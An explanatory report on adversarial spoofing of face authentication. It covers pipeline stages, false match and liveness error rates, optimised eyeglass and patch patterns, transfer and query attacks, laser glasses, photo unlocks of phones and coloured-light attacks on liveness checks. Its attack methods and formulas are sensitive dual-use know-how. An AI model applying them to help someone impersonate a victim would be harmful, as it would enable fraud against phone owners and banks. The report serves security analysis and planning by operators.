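# Adversarial spoofing of face recognition authentication: the risk to deployed systems and the case for planning against it

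## How face authentication works and where it can be attacked

Face authentication software checks that a live face belongs to the person someone claims to be. It compares a new image of the face with a reference from enrolment, when the system first captured that person's face, and accepts or rejects the claim. People use it to unlock phones, log in to apps, open bank accounts and enter buildings. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use face recognition every day.

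Face recognition software makes mistakes, most of them accidental, such as unlocking a phone for its owner's sister. Adversarial spoofing is a deliberate attempt to cause such a mistake. The attacker uses calculation or search to design an input that exploits errors in the system's models, so that the system accepts the attacker as someone else. How feasible this is depends on the steps between the camera and the decision, and on which of them an outsider can reach.

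Where face authentication can be attacked varies a good deal between deployments, and this report uses three as running examples. The first is phone unlocking, where the manufacturer controls the camera, the chip and the software, and the likely attacker is someone holding a stolen phone. The second is opening a bank account remotely. Applicants film their own faces at home, and the bank's server compares the video with the photograph on an identity document. The camera belongs to the applicant, who may be a fraudster. The third is an office door with a camera beside it and no guard. Nobody sees what a visitor wears or holds up, so, as Cao and colleagues point out, an attack does not have to look natural.

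### From camera to embedding

When an employee arrives at the office door, the camera captures a few frames, and a face detector finds the region of the image that contains a face. Alignment then rotates and scales that region until the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. This step improves accuracy. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) gives the example of FaceNet, a Google model whose accuracy on a standard set of photo pairs rose from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

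The liveness check comes next and decides whether the camera sees a live person or, say, a photograph of one. Standards call it presentation attack detection. The data available for this check depends on the hardware. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, an iPhone's camera projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to build a depth map, and also takes an infrared image. A printed photograph lacks the depth of a real face. The phone also checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. A bank, by contrast, has to accept whatever camera the applicant owns, often an ordinary colour one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* that most research still concerns models that judge liveness from a single frame.

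A quality check then rejects images too poor to compare reliably, for example because they are blurred. In the pipeline that Cao and colleagues study, the liveness check comes first, followed by the quality check and then matching, and failure at any stage ends the attempt. Other products may order the steps differently.

The face image then goes to the matcher, a neural network that turns it into an embedding, which is a list of usually several hundred numbers. Training pushes embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people apart. The individual numbers don't correspond to plain features such as the width of the nose, and an embedding is informative only when compared with another. Matching and liveness detection normally use separate models with separate weaknesses. For example, Apple's *Facial matching security* describes one set of networks for matching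 and an additional network trained to resist photos and masks.

The system compares the new embedding with the enrolled one, commonly by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of their lengths, so that only direction counts. With embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Possible values range from −1 to 1.

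### The threshold and its two errors

The matcher accepts two faces as the same person if their similarity score reaches a threshold. Suppose that almost all pairs of strangers score near 0 but one pair scores 0.58, and that an employee with new glasses scores 0.55 against her own enrolled face. A threshold of 0.60 rejects both the stranger and the employee, while 0.50 accepts both. Better models shrink the overlap between strangers' scores and genuine users' scores, but while any remains, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

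The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, measures both kinds. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the false match rate (FMR) as the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that score below it. False acceptance and false rejection rates are the corresponding figures for a whole login, which may allow several tries. NIST also warns that a similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the faces match. Each developer uses its own scale.

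Current products can run at very strict thresholds. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports results from March 2026 for more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm that ranked 112th on border-crossing photographs wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in a million. So even a fairly ordinary algorithm can nearly exclude chance matches while turning away about one genuine user in a hundred.

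The FMR for particular groups of people can differ greatly from the average, though. NIST reports results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65. An impostor who shares the target's sex, age and origin may therefore be much more likely to be accepted than the nominal rate suggests, even without spoofing.

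Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1 million, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. But the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and Apple recommends a passcode to anyone worried about that.

### One-to-one authentication and one-to-many search

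Phone unlocking is a one-to-one comparison. Anyone who tries to unlock a phone is in effect claiming to be its owner, and the matcher tests that claim by comparing their face with the owner's enrolled face. The bank's check works the same way, except that the person claims an identity by presenting an identity document.

An office door can go either way. If employees tap a badge first, the face only has to confirm the badge. If they simply walk up, the system has to search everyone enrolled, and a stranger gets in by resembling any of them. When the software treats the search as N separate comparisons, the chance that a stranger matches at least one person is

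1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR while that product is small.

With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and 10,000 people enrolled, a stranger who isn't trying to deceive the system has about a 1% chance of matching someone and opening the door. If the true FMR for some group were 1 in 10,000, which is well within the spread that NIST measured, a stranger from that group compared against 10,000 enrolled members of the same group would match somebody about 63% of the time.

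The formula does not fit every product. NIST notes that some search algorithms adjust scores to the enrolled population or never run N separate comparisons, and for some of these, false alarms barely increase as the database grows. It advises operators to know their algorithm and to set the threshold for the group with the worst error rate. For an operator who can choose, requiring a badge seems simpler, because the system then makes a one-to-one comparison and an intruder must also obtain a badge.

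### Why a low false match rate does not limit an attacker

All of these figures describe people who present their own faces and make no effort to deceive, whom testers call zero-effort impostors. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies biometric products, adopted this term in 2017 in place of "Active Impostor Attempt", according to the revision history of its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate accounts for an active attacker, according to Google's Android Developers Blog (2018), so neither is very useful for measuring resistance to attack.

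The false match rate (FMR) measures how often another person's face, drawn at random from a test set, lands close enough to the target's embedding to match. An attacker, however, chooses what to show the camera. The camera can capture many images that no bare human face would produce, such as a face partly covered by a printed pattern, and an ordinary FMR test samples none of these. If one such image scores above the threshold and an attacker can find it, the attacker may get in on most attempts while the measured FMR stays at one in a million.

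The matcher should give a photograph of the target a high score, since it shows the right face. The system then relies on the liveness check to reject the photograph. Testers report two error rates for this check. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given kind that the check accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as fake.

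When an attacker presents a good photograph of the target, the chance of success is close to the APCER. Suppose a liveness check accepts 5% of printed photographs and the matcher has an FMR of one in a million. The photograph will pass the matcher nearly every time, so the risk is close to 5% per attempt. Multiplying APCER by FMR gives 5 in 100 million, which is far too low. Multiplication works only if passing one check is independent of passing the other, and an attacker chooses an input because it might pass both. For genuine users, the error rates roughly add, so a BPCER of 2% and a false rejection rate of 1% at the matcher turn away about 3% of them.

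Google added two measures in Android 8.1 to address this gap. The spoof accept rate measures how often a system accepts a recording or picture of the real user, and the imposter accept rate measures how often it accepts someone mimicking the user. Both account for an attacker but, like APCER, cover only the attacks that the testers thought to try.

### Where an attacker can intervene

Xu and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs trace the route from the physical scene through the device to the server and mark where an attacker could interfere.

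Anyone can change the scene in front of the camera. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a print, a screen, a mask or an altered face. All three example deployments are exposed to this attack, and the office door is perhaps the most exposed because nobody is watching it. An attacker can also target the sensor by changing the light or other signals that reach it, without altering the object, so that the recorded image differs from what a bystander would see.

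An injection attack feeds false images or video into the data path behind the sensor, without showing anything to the lens. The injected material may be a deepfake (synthetic video of the victim), an old recording of the victim or an image with calculated changes. The bank is the most vulnerable to this attack. Xu and colleagues explain that the operating system on an applicant's device cannot verify that a video stream comes from a real camera, and that whoever controls the device can manipulate what it registers as a camera. At the office door, an attacker would need access to the employer's wiring or network. On an iPhone, the matching runs inside the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip, and an app learns only whether authentication succeeded.

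An attacker could also target the models themselves by planting a flaw in them during training, replacing the software that runs them, or altering the result after the comparison. Xu and colleagues mostly leave such intrusions to conventional security engineering and assume the server is protected.

Enrolment is easy to overlook because it happens before any login. An attacker who gets a false face stored as the reference can pass every later comparison without further spoofing. The stored data can also change after enrolment. Face ID adds to it as the owner's appearance changes, either after a successful match or after a near miss if the user immediately enters the passcode. This spares people from enrolling again when they grow a beard, but it means the security of the stored data depends partly on the passcode.

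Xu and colleagues rate the likelihood of presentation attacks and deepfake injection as high, injected recordings as medium, and digital adversarial attacks as low. These ratings are judgements based on the access each attack requires, not on counts of incidents.

### What makes an attack adversarial

Presentation and injection are routes by which a false input reaches the system, while adversarial spoofing is a way of making that input, so an adversarial input can arrive by either route. A plain photograph held up to a door camera is only a presentation attack, but glasses with a pattern calculated to raise the similarity score are both a presentation attack and an adversarial one. The field uses these terms inconsistently. Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, reported that researchers at the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo launched a taxonomy in September 2026 to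 give the industry a common language for selfie fraud.

The attacker's aim is easy to write down. Let E(x) be the embedding of an image x and T the threshold. Impersonation means finding an image x that the attacker can actually produce, such that

cos(E(x), e_target) ≥ T,

where e_target is the enrolled embedding of a particular other person. Dodging means merely not being recognised as oneself, so the attacker needs cos(E(x), e_self) < T. Kilany and Mahfouz call this obfuscation. Dodging is generally easier, because almost any direction away from one's own embedding will do, while impersonation has to arrive at one particular place. It is also useless for getting into a phone, which rejects unrecognised faces anyway. It pays where a match is bad news, as when someone refused a visa applies again under a new name. A door that searches all employees falls in between: an intruder has to match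 somebody, but has thousands of people to choose from.

Much of the academic literature adds the requirement that humans not notice the change. Kilany and Mahfouz include it in their definition of an adversarial example. This seems too narrow for face authentication, since a conspicuous pattern works well wherever no human is watching.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can repeatedly calculate and make the change to the image that raises the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's answers. Sometimes an answer includes a score, which shows whether the last change helped. Often it is just yes or no, which makes a successful image much harder to find. According to Cao and colleagues, black-box attacks on images usually take 10,000 to a million queries.

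An iPhone requires the passcode after five failed matches, which prevents an attacker from searching for a working adversarial example on the phone itself. But adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools others trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore run a white-box attack on a freely available matcher, then use the five attempts to try the results on the phone.

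## Worn or displayed patterns that fool the face matcher

An attacker can try to fool a face matcher by wearing or holding up an object with a calculated pattern, such as printed eyeglass frames, a sticker or an image on a phone screen. The object covers only part of the face, but the matcher turns the whole image into one embedding, so a pattern in a small region can change that embedding a lot. Researchers showed in 2016 that people could impersonate others this way in the laboratory. There is much less evidence that the attack works against commercial products, and some of the best recent results are for dodging, which means avoiding recognition and doesn't give an attacker access to someone else's phone or bank account.

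### Finding a pattern

Suppose the attacker has a photograph x of their own face and a matcher E that they can run on their own computer. A mask M marks the region that the object will cover, with 1 for each pixel inside it and 0 for each pixel outside. If p is the pattern, the image of the attacker wearing it is

x_p = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The attacker's own face remains wherever M is 0, and the pattern replaces it wherever M is 1. The attack is then an optimisation problem:

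choose p to maximise cos(E(x_p), e_target).

The attacker normally can't read the enrolled embedding e_target, which is stored in the system, so they use the embedding of another photograph of the victim. For dodging, they instead minimise the similarity to their own embedding.

With a white-box model, the search is mostly automatic. The attacker starts with a plain colour and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would raise the score. The attacker then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that helps and repeats, often hundreds of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, may miss the best possible pattern, but the attacker only needs one that scores above the threshold.

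Suppose, as an invented example, that embeddings have only two numbers, the victim's embedding is (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.60. The attacker's bare face gives (5, 1), which scores 1/√26, or 0.20, so the matcher rejects it. Halfway through the search, the pattern has moved the attacker's embedding to (4, 2), which scores 0.45. By the end, the embedding is (3, 3), which scores 0.71, and the matcher accepts the attacker as the victim. The two embeddings still point 45 degrees apart, but the attacker only needed to reach the threshold.

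That score belongs to a single photograph. At a real camera the head turns, the light changes and the printer gets the colours slightly wrong, and any of these can undo the effect. Attackers therefore maximise the average score over many simulated versions of the scene, a method that researchers call expectation over transformation:

choose p to maximise the average of cos(E(t(x_p)), e_target) over random transformations t.

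Each t combines changes in pose, light, position and printed colour. Continuing the invented example, the scores might look like this:

| Condition | No pattern | Pattern optimised on one photograph | Pattern optimised on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera in good light | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Head turned | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Dim light | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

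The pattern optimised on one photograph passes the threshold of 0.60 only when the attacker faces the camera in good light. The pattern optimised on the average never scores as high as the first does in good light, but it passes in all three conditions. But optimising on the average prepares a pattern only for the conditions the attacker simulated, and a wider range of conditions makes it harder to find one pattern that works in all of them.

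### The eyeglass frames of 2016

Wearable attacks of this kind go back to 2016, when Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition networks in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They had white-box access to three networks, all classifiers that assign a face to one person on a fixed list instead of comparing two embeddings. The lists held 2,622, 143 and 10 people. The search works the same way, but the attacker raises the probability of the target's name instead of a cosine similarity.

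The researchers first edited digital images directly. When they changed the whole face, every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded against the largest network, and the changes were probably too small for people to see. Such an attack could hardly work in the physical world, because the changes averaged 1.7 per pixel, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9.

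They then confined the changes to eyeglass frames covering about 6.5% of the image, where bold colours look less out of place. Every digital dodging attempt still succeeded. Digital impersonation succeeded in 91.67% of attempts against the network with 2,622 people and in all attempts against the two smaller ones.

For the physical tests, three of the researchers wore printed frames that cost about 22 cents each. The researchers had optimised each pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer, with small random shifts of the frames, and favoured smooth patterns and colours their printer could reproduce. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera with neutral expressions, in a room without exterior windows. Each wearer tried to impersonate one randomly chosen target on each of the two smaller networks, and the researchers took 30 to 50 photographs per session.

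| People on the network's list | Target | Photographs in which the target ranked first | Photographs in which the target also passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | A fellow researcher | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

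The threshold is the minimum probability the network must assign to its answer before the system accepts it. Sharif and colleagues chose thresholds that still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs. They suggested that a success rate of one in six might be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. That applies only to a system without a threshold, because neither of the two weakest impersonations passed the threshold in any photograph.

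The attack succeeded in 100% of digital tests. When people wore the frames, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target. Six pairings are too few to establish a typical rate, but they show that a person with full knowledge of a network can sometimes impersonate a chosen target with a cheap printed object, even across differences in sex and age.

The study is harder to apply to a bank or a phone. A classifier that must choose one of ten people is much easier for an impostor to fool than a one-to-one comparison. On the 143-person network, the threshold accepted 0.4% of zero-effort impostors, 4,000 times the one-in-a-million rate at which current matchers can operate. A stricter threshold would probably have stopped more of the attacks, but one strict enough to reject every zero-effort impostor cut the acceptance of genuine users to 41.42%. Current matchers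 can be that strict without rejecting so many genuine users. On the other hand, the researchers had trained both networks to recognise the wearers themselves, which made impersonation harder than it would be for an unknown intruder.

Dodging was easier. All three wearers dodged both networks in at least 80% of photographs, although one needed larger frames against the ten-person network. The same team later produced more robust and less conspicuous frames, described in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019).

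### Transfer from a substitute model

Banks and phone makers don't usually release their matchers, so a real attacker usually lacks the access that Sharif and colleagues had. The attacker can instead run the whole search on a substitute model and hope the pattern transfers to the real one. Transfer is plausible because many matchers are trained for the same task on similar photographs and tend to share some errors. Attackers can improve their chances by optimising against several substitutes at once, since a pattern that fools all of them is less likely to depend on an error specific to one.

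In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well impersonation attacks transfer from one face matcher to another. Several of them work at Mashang Consumer Finance, a Chinese lender. They used a portable projector to cast a calculated pattern onto the attacker's face. The attacker doesn't have to print anything, but projection has its own losses in colour and resolution. Five real people and five artificial heads or masks served as attackers. The team tested three public matchers, using each in turn as the substitute for calculating the pattern.

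Grey patterns calculated on the public matcher ArcFace gave the real people an average similarity to the target of 0.77 in digital images and 0.67 after projection. On FaceNet, which was not used to calculate them, the same patterns scored 0.77 digitally and 0.71 after projection. Across all the experiments, scores were on average 14% lower in the physical attack than in the digital one, but nearly every attacker passed the threshold.

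These results are much better for the attacker than those of 2016, but the test was lenient. Jiang and colleagues used the thresholds that give the highest accuracy on a standard set of photo pairs, 0.28 for ArcFace and 0.43 for FaceNet. An operator who wants a very low false match rate would set them higher. The researchers also counted only the best of three photographs. A plastic head that fools a matcher would still have to get past a liveness check.

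They then sent ten photographs of projected patterns to three commercial services, which returned average confidence scores of 70.2% (Face++), 80.7% (Baidu) and 45.8% (Tencent). The patterns evidently had some effect on models the researchers had never seen. But each vendor uses its own scale and threshold, so the averages aren't success rates and can't be fairly compared between vendors.

A transfer attack can fail on a product because the matcher learned from different data, the software crops and adjusts the image differently, or the camera records the pattern in colours the attacker did not expect. The attacker discovers these problems only at the camera, where a lockout may allow just a few attempts. Another component can still reject a pattern that reaches the matcher's threshold. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025), attacks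 designed for the matcher alone are less practical in complete systems because the liveness model catches a substantial number of them. Some attackers therefore target both models together, for example with coloured light.

### Repeated queries

An attacker who can submit many images to the real system doesn't need a substitute model. In a query attack, the attacker submits an image, checks the system's response, keeps any change that helped and tries again. A transfer attack lacks this feedback from the real model.

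Sharif and colleagues tried this on Face++, a commercial cloud service that customers can train on their own photographs. They enrolled ten people and attempted four impersonations three times each, changing only a pair of glasses in the image. All twelve attempts succeeded, and the average number of queries for each impersonation ranged from 25 to 134, far below the 10,000 or more that Cao and colleagues describe as usual. Much of the difference probably comes from the small number of enrolled people and the form of the answers, since Face++ returned its three most likely names with a confidence score for each. The researchers edited the images digitally and never printed these glasses.

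Cloud services limit the rate of queries, but the limits mostly slow attackers down. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) lists some of these limits, including those of Microsoft's Azure Face, which allows 20 queries a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. Making 10,000 queries would take a little over eight hours on the free tier and about 17 minutes on a paid one.

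A finished product is harder to attack than a cloud service. A phone or a door lock generally shows only whether it accepted the face. The attacker must also present each new pattern to a physical camera, where small changes in pose or light between attempts can hide the effect of a change in the pattern. A lockout after a handful of failures stops the search for a working pattern almost immediately. A bank can also count failed logins, and thousands against one account should be easy to notice.

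Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) relied on transfer in *From Pixels to Reality* because they considered direct optimisation against a real camera infeasible without its gradients or enough queries. An attacker can also combine queries with transfer by running the queries on a substitute and then using the finished pattern on the target. This avoids the lockout, but the pattern may not transfer.

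### Patches that only prevent recognition

Kaznacheev and colleagues used that combination to make GaP, a grey patch worn on the forehead and intended only for dodging. They built it from soft blobs of light and dark, at each step keeping the blob that most reduced the similarity between two pictures of the same person. The search took roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries to ArcFace, which returned only scores.

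In digital tests on a standard set of photographs, the patch pushed 80.7% of genuine pairs below ArcFace's threshold and 86.4% below that of FaceNet, which was not used in the search for the pattern. Against ArcFace, a plain grey rectangle succeeded in 2.3% of cases and a picture of another person's forehead in 5.7%, so nearly all of the patch's effect came from its calculated pattern. However, the forehead picture succeeded in 68.2% of cases against FaceNet. Much of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may therefore come from covering or replacing part of the face, which requires no calculation.

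Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. In some frames the matcher gave a stranger in the database a higher score than the wearer's own reference photograph. This falls short of impersonation, because the stranger's score may fall below the threshold and the wearer did not choose the stranger. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test any commercial system.

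Leonenkova and colleagues tested an attack they call DiPA, in which the attacker shows a patch on a smartphone held in front of the lower face. The attacker doesn't have to print the pattern and can replace it in a moment. The researchers optimised the patches on three public matchers and tried them on a commercial face recognition camera whose software they could not inspect. Five volunteers each used five patches, with five trials per patch, for a total of 125 trials for each version of the method.

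The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 56% of trials when the phone showed a patch from the version of the method that favours smooth patterns, and in 48% with the version that does not. Patches from three earlier methods, shown on the same kind of screen, succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. A black screen, a white screen or a random pattern in the same position did not prevent recognition, so covering the mouth with a phone was not enough to cause the failures.

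DiPA is good evidence that a pattern calculated on public models can interfere with a commercial camera's face recognition without any queries to the camera. But it too is a dodging attack, because the camera failed to recognise volunteers who were authorised users. At the office door, this would keep an employee out. To let an intruder in, the patch would have to bring the intruder's embedding close to an enrolled employee's, which the experiment did not attempt.

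### Some victims are much easier than others

The mixed results of 2016 suggested that successful impersonation depends heavily on the pairing of attacker and victim. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a University of Kansas experiment that supports this with more people and a different kind of disturbance. The researchers fitted eyeglasses with a small infrared laser that points at the camera. People can't see the light, but the camera records it as a bright, blurred pattern over the face. At the right strength, the light can make the matcher mistake the wearer for somebody else. Stronger light hides the wearer's identity, and even stronger light stops the software from detecting a face.

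In the first, unguided impersonation test, fifteen people tried to pass as five randomly chosen targets, using 190 laser settings each. Of the 14,250 combinations of person, target and setting, 45 succeeded, or about 0.3%. For two of the five targets, no wearer succeeded at any setting. Unguided dodging worked at about 9% of settings.

Wang and colleagues therefore developed a guided version. An attacker who knows the matcher and the enrolled faces simulates the laser's effect on a computer, then picks the wearers, targets and settings most likely to work. The researchers give an example success rate of 80% within eight seconds for guided attacks, which include dodging as well as impersonation. The improvement comes largely from information that an outsider would not normally have. A criminal group might get photographs of a company's staff, but the matcher is harder to obtain.

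The attack is much easier if the attacker can impersonate any enrolled user rather than a specific one. In physical tests with 1,000 enrolled users and DeepFace, a matcher from Facebook, each of the 15 wearers passed as at least one user. In simulations with 15 laser settings, the wearers together matched 181 to 722 of the users, depending on the formula the system used to compare embeddings. These results apply to the office door if the system searches all employees. If visitors have to tap a badge first, the unguided results for chosen targets are more relevant.

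### Tests on commercial services and phones

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, includes an exercise in which MITRE's own red team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses) targeted a commercial face identification service. The team used a valid account to query the service and find out which people it could identify. They then trained a substitute model on open data, optimised a patch on it with expectation over transformation, and printed the patch. The printed patch made the service return wrong identities that the team had chosen. This impersonation shows that the transfer route can work against a commercial model.

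MITRE named no vendor and gave no success rate or number of attempts. An earlier write-up of the exercise, on the *Case Studies Page* of a predecessor to ATLAS, lists no source for it either. According to that version, the team submitted the patch through the service's programming interface. The exercise may therefore have involved neither a camera controlled by the operator nor a liveness check, both of which an intruder at a door would face.

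*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that RealAI, a Chinese company with roots in Tsinghua University, tried to unlock 20 phones with a pair of glasses. The team calculated a pattern for the eye region from a photograph of the phone's owner, printed it and stuck it to the frames. All 19 Android phones unlocked within 15 minutes, but the iPhone 11 did not. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. RealAI also reported passing the face checks of some government and financial apps and opening a bank account online in the owner's name.

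This was impersonation on finished products, using little more than a photograph of the victim. If the account is accurate, it matters more for operators than any of the laboratory studies, but RealAI does not appear to have published the details needed to judge it. Kang does not name the 19 Android models or give the success rate per attempt, the number of people who wore the glasses, the number of tries each phone took, or how the team dealt with lockouts. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test from this report.

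A comparison with an ordinary photograph would have been especially useful. The pattern came from a picture of the owner, and some of the phones might have unlocked for a plain print of the owner's eyes or face. If so, the demonstration would be stronger evidence of weak liveness checks than of the power of calculated patterns. Many phones of the period had little hardware to tell a print from a face. Two security consultants, Gonzalez and Moles (2022, *Facial Recognition Research*), tested phones that relied on a single ordinary selfie camera.

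The iPhone's resistance fits this explanation, because the phone uses a depth map and an infrared image, which a pattern calculated for colour photographs does not control. But RealAI tested only one iPhone, and Kang does not report why the attack failed, so the result is weak evidence that depth cameras stop such attacks in general.

RealAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells AI security, and after the phone test its researchers recommended that face recognition apps add modules to detect adversarial examples. In 2024 the company launched a tool for detecting AI-generated content, according to *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* (Sun, 2024). This commercial interest doesn't make the result false, and security firms find many real flaws. It seems reasonable to believe that the team unlocked the phones, but to treat 19 out of 20 as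 the result of one company's demonstration on phones sold by early 2021, not as a success rate for phones in use today.

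## Attacks that defeat the liveness check as well

An impostor wearing glasses with a calculated pattern has a live face but has to make it match the victim's. A photograph of the victim already matches, so an impostor who holds one up only has to fool the liveness check. Researchers have done this against research models and depth cameras and, with much more varied success, against commercial products.

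### Why a photograph satisfies the matcher

Matchers are trained to ignore whatever varies between pictures of the same person, such as the camera, the lighting and the background. A print of the victim's face differs from the enrolled picture in much the same ways, so it gets a high score. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests in which matchers accepted more than 90% of prints and replayed videos, with few exceptions, the most notable being an algorithm that also rejected many genuine users. Matchers that recognise genuine users better seem to accept more fakes. In *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021), a matcher built on FaceNet accepted 96.87% of faces replayed on a screen.

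A stricter match threshold probably does little against a good photograph, which can score about as high as the victim in person, but it does more against a rough likeness. Ibsen and colleagues cite a test of custom silicone masks on two commercial systems. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the systems accepted up to 28.2% of the masks. At the stricter setting of 0.01%, they rejected the masks.

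A photograph is enough where the liveness check is weak. Adam Speight of the British consumer group Which? reported in 2026 that a printed photo of the owner had unlocked 133 of the 208 phones its laboratories had tested since October 2022. In July 2026, TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* reported a similar result from the Consumers' Association, in which a photo fooled 92 of 133 phones that were still on sale. These tests used no computed adversarial pattern, so they make it more likely that some of the phones in RealAI's 2021 demonstration would have unlocked for an ordinary print.

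iPhones, Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 were among the phones that resisted Which?'s photographs. The Pixels use a flat camera image, so a good liveness check can stop plain prints without a depth camera. Biometric Update notes that banking apps and digital wallets no longer accept the weaker Android face unlock, which limits what a thief with a photograph can access.

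### How a liveness check goes wrong

A liveness check is usually a neural network trained on examples of live faces and of fakes. It learns cues that separate the two, such as the texture of paper, the edge of a print or the interference pattern of a screen. An unfamiliar kind of fake may lack those cues. Ibsen and colleagues study T-shirts with a face printed on the chest, worn by an attacker who hides their own face. Two face recognition systems matched about 99% of these shirts to the person pictured. The best of five liveness methods had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, meaning that at that setting it accepted one shirt in eight and rejected one genuine user in eight.

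An attacker can also search deliberately for a fake that the check accepts. If L is the liveness check, Q the quality score and q the lowest quality the system allows, an image x gets through when

L(x) = live, Q(x) ≥ q and cos(E(x), e_target) ≥ T.

A photograph of the victim normally meets the second and third conditions already, so the attacker has to meet the first without breaking the other two. This looks easier than moving one person's embedding close to another's, because the image only has to fall somewhere on the live side of the boundary. Dodging has a similarly broad target, but this attack gives the attacker access.

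Cao and colleagues explain that some systems run the liveness check and the matcher in parallel and combine their results. Even then, a fake that fails the liveness check is rejected even if it matches perfectly, so the researchers treat that check as the most important part of the pipeline and the hardest to attack.

### AdvColor: a printed face under coloured light

The AdvColor attack shines coloured light on a printed photograph. Three of the researchers who developed it work at Ping An Technology, part of a Chinese insurance group.

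The attack begins on a computer, where the researchers converted a picture of a fake face to grey and tinted it with a single colour. A colour has only three values to adjust (red, green and blue), while a pattern on a pair of glasses can have thousands, so the search is far smaller. It needs only the liveness model's answer, "live" or "fake", without confidence scores or access to the model's internals.

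A single refusal doesn't show how close the colour came to being accepted. The researchers therefore used expectation over transformation, as attackers do for printed patterns, and tested each colour in dozens of simulated scenes. If the check accepts one colour in 3 of 40 scenes and another in 9, the second is the better one to refine. The search method, particle swarm optimisation, keeps a group of candidate colours and repeatedly moves each one towards the best colours found so far.

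A colour that fools the liveness check can still ruin the picture for the later stages, so the search also takes account of image quality:

choose c to minimise the average cost over random scenes t,

where a scene costs 1 if the liveness check rejects the image, and λ × (1 − Q) if it accepts it. The weight λ sets how much quality matters. Suppose λ is 1. An invented colour that passes in 90% of scenes with a quality of 0.3 costs 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. Another that passes in 80% of scenes with a quality of 0.6 costs 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the search prefers it.

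In a trial on 50 images, a search that ignored quality fooled the liveness model every time, but only 29% of the images passed the whole pipeline. When the search included the quality term at the weight the researchers chose, 94% passed.

They then ran the full search on 200 images, still in simulation. Every image fooled the liveness model and 94% passed all three stages. Four general-purpose attacks, which alter individual pixels, failed completely once the simulated scenes varied.

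The search took an average of 24,315 queries. The researchers also report a figure of 34 for a version that ignored image quality and the variation between scenes. An attacker couldn't make 24,000 attempts at an office door, so the search requires a copy of the liveness model or a service that doesn't limit queries.

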